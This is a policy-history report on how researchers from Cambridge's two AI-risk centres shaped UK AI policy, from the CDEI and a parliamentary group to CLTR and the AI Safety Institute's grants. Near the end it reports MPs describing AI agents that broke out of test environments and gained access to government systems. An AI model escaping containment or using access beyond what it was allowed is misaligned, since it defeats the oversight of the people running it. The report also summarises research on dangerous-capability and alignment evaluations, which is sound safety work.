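# From Cambridge's Existential-Risk Centres to UK AI Policy Posts

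## The two Cambridge centres and their advice to government before 2022

The University of Cambridge has two research centres that study the long-term risks and effects of artificial intelligence. Since the mid-2010s their researchers have given evidence to Parliament and advised civil servants, and a few have gone on to policy jobs.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is the older of the two. The philosopher Huw Price, the Astronomer Royal Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn founded it in November 2012, according to the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, a 2021 account of the centre's effects outside academia. CSER works on risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Its subjects include AI, biotechnology and climate change.

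The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI, or LCFI in some sources) studies only AI, both its opportunities and its dangers. It opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a research charity, and has partners at Oxford, Imperial College London and Berkeley. The two centres share people. Price was also CFI's academic director, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has worked for both, directs their joint programme, AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR). The programme covers foresight, governance, safety and the global politics of AI. CFI's page *AI: Futures and responsibility* lists Jess Whittlestone as a senior research fellow from 2018 to 2021. Shahar Avin joined CSER's staff in 2015.

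Three younger organisations are also relevant. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) is an independent think tank on extreme risks that was active by 2021, when it published *Future Proof*. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has been the ministry responsible for AI since February 2023. That November it launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and does safety research but is not a regulator, according to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Neither DSIT nor AISI existed when the centres gave the advice described below, so the civil servants they dealt with mostly worked elsewhere, often in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

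### Who counts as a mover, and what counts as influence

In this report, a mover is someone who was employed by CSER or CFI and then took a post in UK AI policy, including on secondment (a temporary posting with the original job kept open). Research affiliates and people who only studied at Cambridge belong in a separate list. An affiliate has a formal link to a centre but may not be on its payroll, and a Cambridge degree doesn't show that someone knew the centres' research.

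Counting every affiliate as someone who moved from the centres into a policy post would make the centres look like a much bigger source of policy staff than they were. Sam Hilton helped to run the APPG for Future Generations, a parliamentary group with close ties to CSER. The group's *About the Secretariat* page lists him as a CSER research affiliate and as co-director of a separate think tank. Natalie Jones was a doctoral student and an affiliate when she co-wrote the paper that led to the group, and joined CSER's staff only in October 2019.

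Evidence of influence comes in three grades. The strongest is *acknowledged* influence, where an official cites the research or advice or says that it mattered. The next is a *textual match*, where a policy contains something a Cambridge researcher had earlier recommended, but nobody in government has said where the idea came from. Several organisations often recommend the same thing, so each can cite the match as evidence of its own influence. The weakest is an *overlap of people*, where the only evidence is that somebody from a centre attended the relevant meeting or took the relevant job.

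Much of the evidence for the centres' acknowledged influence before 2022 comes from two documents that the university wrote about itself. UK universities submit impact case studies to the Research Excellence Framework, a periodic national assessment that helps to set their funding, so they have an incentive to claim a lot. Cambridge submitted one case study for each centre in 2021. *Pathways to Linking Science and Policy in the Field of Global Risk*, CSER's guide to policy work by Rios Rojas, Richards and Rhodes, reminds researchers that effects on public policy count in the assessment. The university's summaries therefore call for some scepticism. The testimonials supporting them are stronger evidence, because a civil servant, the head of a foundation and a member of the House of Lords each put their name to a particular claim.

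### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to advise it on the ethics and governance of data and AI. Cambridge's part in this began in 2016, when CSER, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and two smaller organisations sent joint written evidence to an inquiry by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee. They proposed a commission modelled on the one Baroness Warnock led on IVF in the early 1980s. The committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, published in October 2016, described that proposal and recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence, based at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The commission would set principles for the use of AI and advise ministers on regulation.

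The University of Cambridge gives Price more credit than the MPs did. Its case study for CFI, *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, says the committee "agreed with Price's suggestion of a governance body". The paragraph it cites does not mention Price and credits the four organisations jointly, including CSER but not CFI. As a founder of CSER, Price may well have contributed to the evidence, but others were making the same argument. The MPs noted that a group called Future Advocacy had also asked for a Warnock-style commission, and that the innovation charity Nesta wanted a "Machine Intelligence Commission". Taken alone, this evidence would be only a textual match with at least three possible sources. The match is also loose, because the body that followed took shape inside DCMS, not at the Turing Institute.

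CFI made the case for a new body again in written evidence to the House of Lords committee on AI, which reported in 2018, and its researchers discussed the idea with civil servants. The DCMS team drafting the CDEI's remit consulted them several times. Cora Govett, a deputy director at DCMS whose team did the early work, wrote a testimonial for the case study crediting CFI, and especially its executive director Stephen Cave, with critical help in establishing that the government needed such a body. She wrote that Cave "heavily shaped CDEI's early programme of work". He and his colleagues also attended roundtables and contributed to a discussion paper on "targeting".

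Govett, an official who was in a position to know, acknowledges the centre's influence, but her account supports a narrower claim than the university's headline. In the case study's summary, the university says CFI research led to the inclusion of AI governance in the CDEI's remit. Further down, it calls the centre only "partly responsible" for this and concedes that CFI was "one of many organisations lobbying" for such a body. Govett cites none of the centre's papers. She praises a well-informed person who gave practical advice while the plans were still open, which is a real contribution, but a different one from a research finding that changes a policy.

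By February 2024 the CDEI was a directorate of DSIT, and the government renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, as PublicTechnology reported in *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise* (2024). Eleven months later DSIT split up the unit. According to the unit's closing blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), work on AI in the public sector moved to the Government Digital Service, work on AI assurance to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and the team studying public attitudes to a digital inclusion team.

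### The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers with a shared interest. It registers with Parliament and can invite ministers to speak, but it has no power over legislation. The APPG for Future Generations is easier to trace to Cambridge than the CDEI, because the recommendation was published and one of the people who wrote it then helped to carry it out.

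Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018), in *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, asked how a political system could give weight to people not yet born, who have no vote. They compared institutions in Finland, Hungary, Israel, Scotland, Singapore and Wales, and found that politicians tend to turn against bodies that get too much power too early. Israel's institution could veto legislation and lasted from 2001 to 2006. Hungary's commissioner could bring legal cases and brought many, until a new government scaled back the office after about four years. Finland's parliamentary committee, which can only study and advise, dates from 1993 and has outlasted all the others.

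They concluded that Britain should start small. In the full text, which Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2024) reprinted in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, the first recommendation is an APPG. It would need only ten interested parliamentarians, and CSER or the Future of Humanity Institute might support it. A joint committee of both Houses to scrutinise every government bill could come later. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan also wanted any such institution to have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology, since nearly all the foreign examples had covered only the environment or general planning.

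The group formed in the autumn of 2017 and held its launch in Parliament on 22 January 2018, shortly before the paper came out in the journal *Futures* on 1 February. The research was older than the paper. Its authors had presented it at a CSER conference in 2016, and *New APPG for Cross-Party Dialogue on Future Generations* (2017), published that December by FDSD, a small think tank, already traced the group to research at Cambridge. The research could therefore have led to the group's formation, though the published article came too late to do so.

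Accounts differ on who created the group. The University of Cambridge wrote in a 2021 case study that "CSER researchers created that APPG" together with MPs and peers, but at the launch CSER had said that Cambridge students created it. *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Hilton, 2021) names the two founders as the students Tildy Stokes and Natalie Jones. CSER hosted the group's secretariat for the first year, and Lord Rees, CSER's co-founder, was one of the group's first members. The case study describes the staff, affiliates and students who took part collectively as "CSER researchers".

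Two testimonials support the claim that the centre mattered. The group's coordinator stated that it would not exist without CSER's research, which is believable but does not come from an outsider. Lord Bird, who became co-chair in February 2019, is a better witness. He confirmed that his campaign for a Future Generations Bill would not have started without the centre's work, and CSER researchers advised on the drafting. This too is acknowledged influence, but on a peer and a group without powers, which is some way short of influence on government policy. It also came in part from people close to CSER acting on their own advice. The centre later published guidance based on the experience, in which Rios Rojas and colleagues advise researchers who want to start an APPG to write a short paper "as a basis for generating buy-in", build a database of parliamentarians and then work through their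 contacts.

By August 2020 the group had 75 parliamentarians as members, with roughly one year of full-time staff work in total. It later lapsed. In December 2025 a member of its former secretariat reviewed its achievements in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (weeatquince, 2025), which mentions "the APPG not existing for a while" in a note on donations.

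### The Nuffield roadmap and the Lords inquiry

CFI also contributed research to the planning of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body with £5 million over five years to study the ethics of data and AI. The Nuffield Foundation, a charity that funds social research, was planning the institute in 2017 and 2018 and paid CFI to survey the open questions. Whittlestone was the lead author of the resulting research roadmap, published in 2019, and Cave was a co-author. Tim Gardam, then the foundation's chief executive, wrote in a testimonial for the University of Cambridge that CFI's conclusions "are now reflected in the Institute's mission statement and strategy".

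Here a named piece of research shaped an organisation's plans, and the person in charge said so, which is more specific than anything Govett wrote about the CDEI. This evidence is limited, however, because Gardam had commissioned the research for exactly this purpose and the Ada Lovelace Institute is not part of the government. The institute did stay close to policy. When DSIT founded AISI in 2023, it said AISI's studies of societal impact would build on the work of bodies including the institute and the CDEI.

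The last case before 2022 is an inquiry by the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning into how the country plans for extreme risks. Cave and Simon Beard of CSER gave evidence on 13 January 2021. The committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2021) records Cave's objection that the national risk assessment reduced digital technology to two hazards, cyberattack and disinformation. He said that a committee studying the steam engine in this way 200 years ago would have worried about exploding boilers and missed the industrialisation of warfare. He wanted the government to start from bad outcomes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and ask how AI made each more likely. Beard complained that the assessment looked only at the immediate future and that its secrecy kept outside experts from checking it.

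A fortnight later CSER followed up with *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, in which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues urged the government to do more horizon scanning across different kinds of risk, to assess risks at the earliest stages of buying new technology, especially for defence, and to invest in the regulation, auditing and academic research that could hold AI developers to account. They also listed the APPG among the policies CSER had proposed.

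The hearing and the submission alone establish access and an overlap of people, but they do not show what the peers did with the evidence. The connections around the inquiry make that harder to judge. Lord Rees sat on the committee that heard Beard, a researcher from the centre he had co-founded. Hilton counts the creation of the committee among the successes of the APPG, which CSER had housed. A sympathetic reader may see a small group getting a neglected subject onto Parliament's agenda by several routes at once. A sceptic may answer that these routes all start in the same few offices in Cambridge, so they are not independent signs of influence.

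Avin led the drafting of the written evidence, and Whittlestone was one of his four co-authors. Her fellowship at Cambridge ended the same year.

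## Jess Whittlestone and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

During her doctorate in behavioural science at Warwick, Whittlestone worked part-time for a year at the Behavioural Insights Team, a company that began as a Cabinet Office unit and applies behavioural research to public policy. Some of her projects there involved advising government departments on data science and machine learning. In an interview for CSER's *Meet the Researcher* (2021), she recalled that policymakers were keen to use these tools despite not really understanding what they could do. She came to Cambridge in 2018, when CFI hired her for a postdoctoral post in AI policy. She led the Nuffield roadmap there, later worked across both Cambridge centres and became deputy director of AI:FAR.

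Whittlestone joined CLTR as Head of AI Policy in March 2022, when the think tank was about two years old. According to CLTR's announcement, she was one of its first two hires beyond its founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, who wanted a team of six by that summer. By May 2025 it had 17 staff and an office in Whitehall, Mercer told applicants in *Appointment of Director of Operations* (CLTR, 2025).

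Whittlestone no longer runs the AI team. CLTR's staff page listed her as a Senior Adviser in April 2026. Some profiles are out of date. *Dr Jess Whittlestone*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP), still lists her as Head of AI Policy. Tommy Shaffer Shane, once an AI policy manager on her team, was director of AI policy by September 2025. Hamish Hobbs has since taken over that title, according to *Hamish Hobbs*, a profile by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

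CLTR had ties to Cambridge before it hired Whittlestone. Mercer, a former head of external affairs at the Department for International Development, is a CSER research affiliate, according to CLTR's *Angus Mercer*. Both founders had written *Future Proof* with her in 2021.

### How a think tank reaches government

CLTR has no official powers. It publishes briefings, answers government consultations, gives evidence to parliamentary committees (including the Commons science committee) and advises officials in private. Whittlestone already had access to officials when she worked at Cambridge, advising the CDEI and the Office for AI, which was then the government's AI policy unit. But CLTR hired her to lead its work on developing AI recommendations and advocating for them, whereas universities employ researchers mainly to produce research.

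Whittlestone could publish what she liked, and ministers were free to ignore it. Civil servants, by contrast, draft policy, can see confidential material and can spend public money with a minister's approval, but they can't campaign in public for something the minister has rejected.

This affects how far anyone can trace her influence. A published briefing can be dated and compared with later policy. Private advice usually leaves no public trace unless an official describes it, as Cora Govett did for CFI's work on the CDEI. CLTR may have had more influence through private meetings than its publications suggest, or less. Without testimony like Govett's, comparing its publications with later policy can show only that the texts match.

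### What Whittlestone and her co-authors recommended

*Future Proof* came out in June 2021, nine months before Whittlestone joined CLTR. CSER lists eleven authors, including the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, CLTR's two founders, and Haydn Belfield of CSER. Several worked on AI governance, so the AI chapter can't be credited to Whittlestone alone.

The chapter recommended that the government get better at foresight and at tracking progress in AI research. It also recommended bringing in technical experts through a scheme like TechCongress, which places technologists in the offices of the US Congress, and providing free computing power for safety research and socially beneficial projects. It said Britain should keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons and press other countries to do the same, and that the Ministry of Defence should revise its definition of lethal autonomous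 weapons.

Whittlestone developed the point about tracking progress in the CSER interview of April 2021, where she described an "information asymmetry" between those who build AI and those who try to govern it. She suggested that governments needed more capacity to monitor the technology. That August, she and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, published a full proposal, *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that AI changes faster than legislation, so a government that waits for harm to become obvious will act late, and that a government without its own measurements has to rely on what companies choose to disclose.

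Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to analyse deployed systems continuously for harms and to develop measures of impact where none existed. They also wanted governments to follow research through publications and benchmark results, and to judge how mature AI was in fields that mattered to policy. They suggested starting with small pilot projects. The idea fitted Whittlestone's other work at Cambridge. Her publications listed by Leverhulme CFI include *Artificial Canaries* (2021), a paper on how to identify early warning signs of transformative progress in AI.

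Two 2023 papers featured on GovAI's *Jess Whittlestone* page dealt with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, published that May, Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind and 20 co-authors, including Whittlestone, Avin and Clark, proposed two kinds of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks or by manipulating people. An alignment evaluation measures whether the model tends to use such capabilities harmfully. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training or release the model, how tightly to secure it, and what to tell governments and the public.

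*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July, with Markus Anderljung of GovAI as lead author. Anderljung and his many co-authors gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation might fail. Dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a released model from causing harm, and models can spread quickly through theft or open publication. They proposed a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register and report to regulators, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Developers would at least assess risks before release, let outsiders examine their models and keep monitoring them afterwards.

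Both papers had authors who worked for AI companies. TIME's profile of Whittlestone reported that she was aware that many people in AI safety and governance work in industry, which exposes them to conflicts of interest. CLTR gave her a post outside the companies, but she still wrote with their staff. Their involvement brought technical knowledge to the papers, but it also makes it harder to tell how much influence the papers had, because the companies were talking to the government themselves.

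### The 2023 briefing with the Alan Turing Institute

In August 2023 CLTR and the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk*, a guide for UK policymakers (Janjeva, Mulani et al., 2023). Whittlestone and Avin were the last two of its five authors. Whittlestone had left Cambridge by then, while Avin was still at CSER and would leave later.

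Their framework covers the sources of AI risk and their likely effects at three stages: design, training and testing; immediate deployment and use; and longer-term deployment and diffusion, as the law firm CMS explained to its clients in *A roadmap to a resilient AI ecosystem* (CMS Law-Now, 2023). The division is useful because different people can act at different stages. Only the developer can change how it trains a model, while a hospital or a bank can decide how to use one, and no single party is responsible for an economy that has gradually come to depend on a few systems.

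Janjeva and colleagues concluded that Britain was not resilient enough to these risks and called for decisive government action. They grouped possible policies by purpose: giving government a clearer view of AI development, promoting good practice, and creating incentives and rules that regulators could enforce. Much of the first group restated the case Whittlestone and Clark had made two years earlier. The last group went further than the government's white paper that March, which had chosen to rely on existing regulators and principles without legal force.

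### The recommendations beside UK policy

*Future Proof* can be compared with three sets of government texts. The National AI Strategy appeared in September 2021, three months after *Future Proof*. In October 2023, DSIT published several papers for the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, including *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, a list of practices for companies. AISI's founding paper followed in November. The table also includes two recommendations on defence and one on computing, which the government dealt with elsewhere.

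| Recommendation | What the government did | Match and grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Better foresight and more technical expertise (*Future Proof*) | Asked the Office for AI to coordinate work on long-term risks, including a look at technical expertise in government (2021) | Partial; textual match |
| Free computing power for safety and socially beneficial research (*Future Proof*) | Funded the AI Research Resource, a set of public supercomputers with wider purposes (2023) | Partial; textual match |
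| No AI in nuclear command and control (*Future Proof*) | Promised human political control of nuclear weapons, without ruling out AI in strategic systems (2022) | Adopted only in part; textual match |
| A revised definition of lethal autonomous weapons (*Future Proof*) | Declined to adopt an official definition (2024) | Not adopted |
| Government measurement and monitoring of AI (Whittlestone and Clark) | Created AISI (2023) | Close on testing models, loose on the rest; textual match |
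| Tests for dangerous capabilities (Shevlane and colleagues) | Included model evaluations in the Bletchley papers and AISI's remit (2023) | Close; at least a textual match |
| Registration, reporting and possible licensing (Anderljung and colleagues) | Relied on voluntary cooperation from companies | Not adopted by November 2026 |

Supporters of CLTR have put the most weight on a passage in the National AI Strategy in which the government said it took seriously the long-term risk of artificial general intelligence whose goals don't match human ones. This was an unusual statement for a government to publish in 2021, and the timing is consistent with influence from *Future Proof*. But CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had been raising the same risk with Parliament since at least 2016. Any of these groups could have influenced the passage, as could officials who had read the same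 books. The passage also committed the government to very little beyond further assessment.

The match on dangerous-capability tests is much closer, because the policy adopts the method as well as the concern. Even here, Whittlestone's share is hard to isolate because the paper has 21 authors. Two of them, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, sat on the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, and a third, Jade Leung, became AISI's chief technology officer. All three had a more direct route into the policy than a think tank did. Separately, Christiano's organisation had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities before its release in March 2023.

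Ministers accepted proposals that would help them understand AI and mostly avoided those that would bind companies or the Ministry of Defence. The House of Lords committee on AI had asked unsuccessfully for a new definition of autonomous weapons in 2018, and *Future Proof* also failed to secure one.

### From government monitoring to the AI Safety Institute

The monitoring proposal is the best case for tracing Whittlestone's influence, because she was one of only two authors, it was specific, and something like it happened within about two years.

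Little followed at first. The National AI Strategy came out less than a month after the paper, too soon for the paper to have affected it much, and didn't set up a body to measure AI systems. Political interest rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the March 2023 white paper, the government promised central functions for monitoring and horizon scanning. In April ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which they later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In June Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government early or priority access to their models. The Taskforce became AISI in November.

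AISI fits the core of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, that a government should employ people who could measure AI for themselves. By October 2026 it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to the AI minister, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. It fits the rest of the proposal less well. The 2021 paper covered AI in general, including ordinary systems already in use and their effects on people. AISI has studied societal impacts, but it mainly tests a small number of frontier models, often before release. That priority is closer to the 2023 evaluation paper than to the paper with Clark.

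Others were making similar proposals by then. In June 2023 the Tony Blair Institute, a much larger think tank with strong political connections, proposed a laboratory called Sentinel to research and test advanced AI. Clark's company, Anthropic, was one of the three that promised access to their models, so ministers could have got the idea from Anthropic rather than from Cambridge or CLTR. The evidence for Whittlestone's influence is a similarity between texts, but it is stronger than the passage in the National AI Strategy because her proposal with Clark came early and described a function that the government later built. It is reasonable to think that Whittlestone helped make the idea familiar in policy circles, but ChatGPT and Sunak's interest probably did more to speed up the change in 2023.

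AISI also still depends on the companies for access, which limits how far it can correct the imbalance of information Whittlestone described. Narayan told Parliament that officials had worked with the laboratories and the US government to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. A month later, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither that access nor the disclosure of incidents, and they recommended new legislation.

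### Preparing for AI emergencies, 2025 and 2026

CLTR's recent work has concentrated on how the government would respond to a serious AI incident. In late September 2025 it published a report by Shaffer Shane on preparing for AI security incidents, timed for the Labour Party conference. Shane had published a CLTR report in 2024 calling for a national system for reporting AI incidents. Whittlestone had built up the team he came from.

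It contains 34 proposals for the government's long-delayed AI bill. They would let ministers compel companies to hand over information and, in an emergency, restrict public access to a model. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises. Shaffer Shane told TIME that without new powers a government might pull its levers in a crisis and find that they were "not really attached to anything". The proposals follow the structure of Britain's approach to biological security, with four aims: anticipating threats, preventing them, preparing for an incident and responding to one. CLTR also wanted a published national AI security strategy, as Nathan Gevao noted in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a summary for the law firm Burges Salmon.

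*Frontier AI Regulation*, which Whittlestone co-wrote in 2023, called for standards that developers must meet before releasing a model. Shaffer Shane instead assumed that Britain wouldn't get such controls and that more dangerous models would be in wider use than he would like, and asked how the country could cope. This was partly a political judgement, because after Donald Trump's return to office Washington increasingly treated rules on individual models as hostile to American business.

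Some of the government's measures in 2026 resemble the report. In September ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, according to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra AI controls* (Howse, 2026). On 12 October Narayan announced that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents, systems that act with little human supervision, cause serious harm. He also said the government was considering how to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to have near misses identified and reported. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

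A government amendment to the bill followed on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment was meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation and consultation. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the new clause would let ministers inspect AI developers anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and penalise those that refused, with very little parliamentary scrutiny. She also objected that Britain relies on American and Chinese models and should avoid rules that delay their arrival. If she is right about the clause, it goes beyond incident reporting and gives ministers some of the power over companies that CLTR wanted.

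These are only partial textual matches. Narayan didn't mention CLTR in his statement to Parliament, and he had more immediate reasons to act. The MPs' report described recent incidents in which AI agents had broken out of test environments and gained access to government systems. Any government would have started planning for emergencies after that, but CLTR had already worked out a set of options in its report.

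The larger proposals had not become law when the MPs reported on 18 November. The MPs listed ten gaps in the UK's framework, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment. CLTR had asked the government to fix both 14 months earlier. There is also little sign of the AI bill for which CLTR wrote its proposals. Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* that the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, had argued in December that a UK AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models.

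## Shahar Avin and the AI Safety Institute's research grants

Avin went to work inside the government, unlike Whittlestone, who left Cambridge to advise it from outside. On 22 May 2024, at an AI summit in Seoul, the technology secretary Michelle Donelan announced up to £8.5 million for research on protecting society from the risks of AI. Avin, then a senior research associate at CSER, would join AISI on secondment and lead the grants programme with Christopher Summerfield, an AISI research director, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*.

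The job suited Avin. According to CSER's profile, he had written his doctoral thesis at Cambridge on how to allocate public money among research projects. In it he argued that reviewers often can't tell in advance which projects will succeed, and proposed combining peer review with a lottery. He had also worked as a software engineer at Google and at start-ups in Israel and Cambridge.

No public record gives the dates of the secondment. The May announcement said only that Avin "will be joining" AISI, and CSER's notice repeated the phrase. He had probably started by October, when applications opened. CSER still listed him among its full-time staff in January 2025, but that is normal during a secondment and doesn't show that he had returned. His present job is also uncertain. In July 2026 a University of Cambridge profile described him as a senior research associate at CSER and didn't mention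 AISI, but the latest work on the profile dates from 2020, so it may be out of date.

### The research Avin brought from CSER

In *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (2018), Avin, Wintle and colleagues proposed a way to compare disasters that different sciences usually study separately. They broke each disaster into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. In one example, nobody has the technology to deflect an asteroid, and its impact throws up dust that spreads around the planet and blocks the sunlight that crops need. In another, a cyberattack spreads through digital networks, shuts down health and security systems, and disrupts power plants.

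Separating the parts can show that very different disasters share a weakness. An asteroid, a huge volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all cut off sunlight, so a way of producing food with little sunlight would help against all three. Avin and his co-authors thought that protecting critical digital systems from error and malice might also help against several kinds of disaster. They added that such a measure isn't automatically a priority, because probability, cost and effectiveness matter too. Their scheme sorts risks but doesn't estimate them. Their table of eight scenarios, including weaponised AI, left out failures of prevention. Including those failures would have split each scenario into many smaller ones.

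Avin's best-known work from that year, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), examines how people might use AI to attack others within about five years. It covers digital attacks such as automated hacking, physical attacks with drones, and political attacks such as targeted propaganda. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in February 2017, which Avin chaired with Miles Brundage of the Future of Humanity Institute. On the first day, specialists in cybersecurity, AI and robotics spoke, and participants then split into groups to discuss possible attacks and defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which measures looked useful and practical. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and further experts.

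The University of Cambridge presents the report as a product of "structured expert elicitation", a family of methods meant to control for bias when experts have little data. The report's appendix describes a looser process, in which a well-organised discussion was followed by a vote.

The university also claims that the report changed how OpenAI publishes research. Brundage and colleagues had suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks of a result before publishing it. In early 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, and the university says this followed CSER's recommendation. The timing fits, but the supporting testimonial came from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of AI companies and other organisations, rather than from OpenAI. Three of the report's 26 authors worked at OpenAI, so the company's staff had helped write the advice. CSER can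 fairly claim some credit for the idea, but it is much harder to show that OpenAI got it from Cambridge.

The House of Lords committee on AI cited the report in 2018. The university's evidence for this is one footnote, which shows that the peers knew of the report but not that it affected their conclusions.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also led to closer collaboration with government. CSER, the Alan Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm, held a series of workshops on "epistemic security", meaning a society's ability to produce, share and judge reliable information. Participants looked at how machine learning was changing propaganda. Avin wrote the resulting report, *Tackling Threats to Informed Decision-Making in Democratic Societies*, with five others, including the lead author, Elizabeth Seger.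 A government laboratory helped organise the work, so at least some officials already thought the subject mattered. What Dstl did with the results is not public.

### Testing a model and protecting a system

The AI Safety Institute (AISI) had concentrated on testing models in its first months, but its new grants programme was for research on systemic AI safety. *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a guide for applicants, defined this as the attempt to safeguard societies and their key infrastructure from the risks of deploying AI. It contrasted this with model safety, which aims to make the model itself less dangerous by testing it for harmful capabilities and developing technical safeguards.

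The AI Safety Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* uses cyberattacks to explain the difference between testing models and systemic research. A test of a model measures how much it could help an attacker. Systemic research measures how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to such an attack and looks for ways to protect it, including with AI. In May, the government gave the example of a project that might try to stop fake images spreading on social platforms rather than change the models that generate them.

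Both kinds of work are needed because a safeguard on one model doesn't protect against another model that lacks it. Some risks also don't come from any single model. AISI wanted to know, for instance, what could go wrong when AI agents from different developers interact, which testing one agent alone can't reveal. The drawback is that the field has no obvious boundary. The scope included critical infrastructure, the economy, schools, the media, the law and health care, and success is hard to define across all of them. AISI partly recognised this. Its main tests of success for the first phase were whether the projects helped identify good subjects for larger grants and whether the researchers reached a shared understanding of the field.

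### The competition and the 20 awards

AISI opened applications in October 2024. Funding began at £4 million and would rise to £8.5 million as the scheme progressed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. The initial £4 million was enough for 20 one-year grants at the maximum of £200,000. AISI ran the competition with the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, both part of UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. The government had also named the Turing Institute as a partner in May.

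Universities, businesses, charities and public bodies could apply if the project leader was based in the UK, and up to 30 per cent of a grant could go to partners abroad. AISI asked for research on how AI might expose weaknesses in society over the next two to five years, and for proposals to test remedies. It also hoped to find research groups it had overlooked or underestimated.

More than 300 applications came in, according to *Strengthening AI resilience*, the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s official list of awards. Over 150 outside reviewers narrowed them to 82. A panel chaired by Siân John of the security company NCC Group assessed the shortlist, and AISI chose the final 20.

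Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham won a grant to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them, a gap that CLTR was also urging the government to fill. At the Turing Institute, Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell proposed to study how AI-enabled disinformation during a security incident might lead to public disorder, a subject close to that of the epistemic security workshops. Janjeva was also the lead author of the 2023 resilience briefing that Avin co-wrote, although the reviewers and the panel had assessed the proposals before AISI chose. Only one of the 20 projects had leaders from the University of Cambridge.

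A third grant went to the science centre of the Health and Safety Executive (the workplace safety regulator) and a partner company for a project on using AI safely in high-hazard environments. Its findings would pass into practice more directly than most. Other projects fit AISI's definition less well. Nick Hawes and Ruth Chang at Oxford, for example, planned to study how AI should handle hard choices, which is at least as much about how a model makes decisions as about the society around it.

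Secondary reports disagree about when AISI made the awards. BABL AI's *UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (2024) gives February 2025 in a 2025 update. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*, reported them as news in March 2026. The later date is wrong, because shortlisted applicants had to submit detailed budgets by 9 January 2025, and by September 2025 AISI had stated on its grants page that the 20 projects had been selected and were under way. Cummings was probably working from AISI's undated list.

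The exact month is less certain. February fits the timetable, but BABL AI also mentions projects led jointly with American researchers, and the official list includes no American institution. The list uses the name AI Security Institute, so AISI probably published it after changing its name on 14 February.

AISI expected the projects to produce useful results within 12 months. It hasn't reported any findings on its public pages about the programme, so outsiders can't yet judge whether the grants made any system safer.

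### Influence or resemblance

Like the 2018 classification, the programme starts with the systems people depend on and how they might fail. Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon* lists protecting energy or health care from an AI-enabled cyberattack as a sample topic, which is close to the example Avin and his co-authors had used. But the 2018 classification covered disasters that could kill a large part of humanity, whereas an applicant to AISI could study a problem in British courts or hospitals without showing that it would spread any further.

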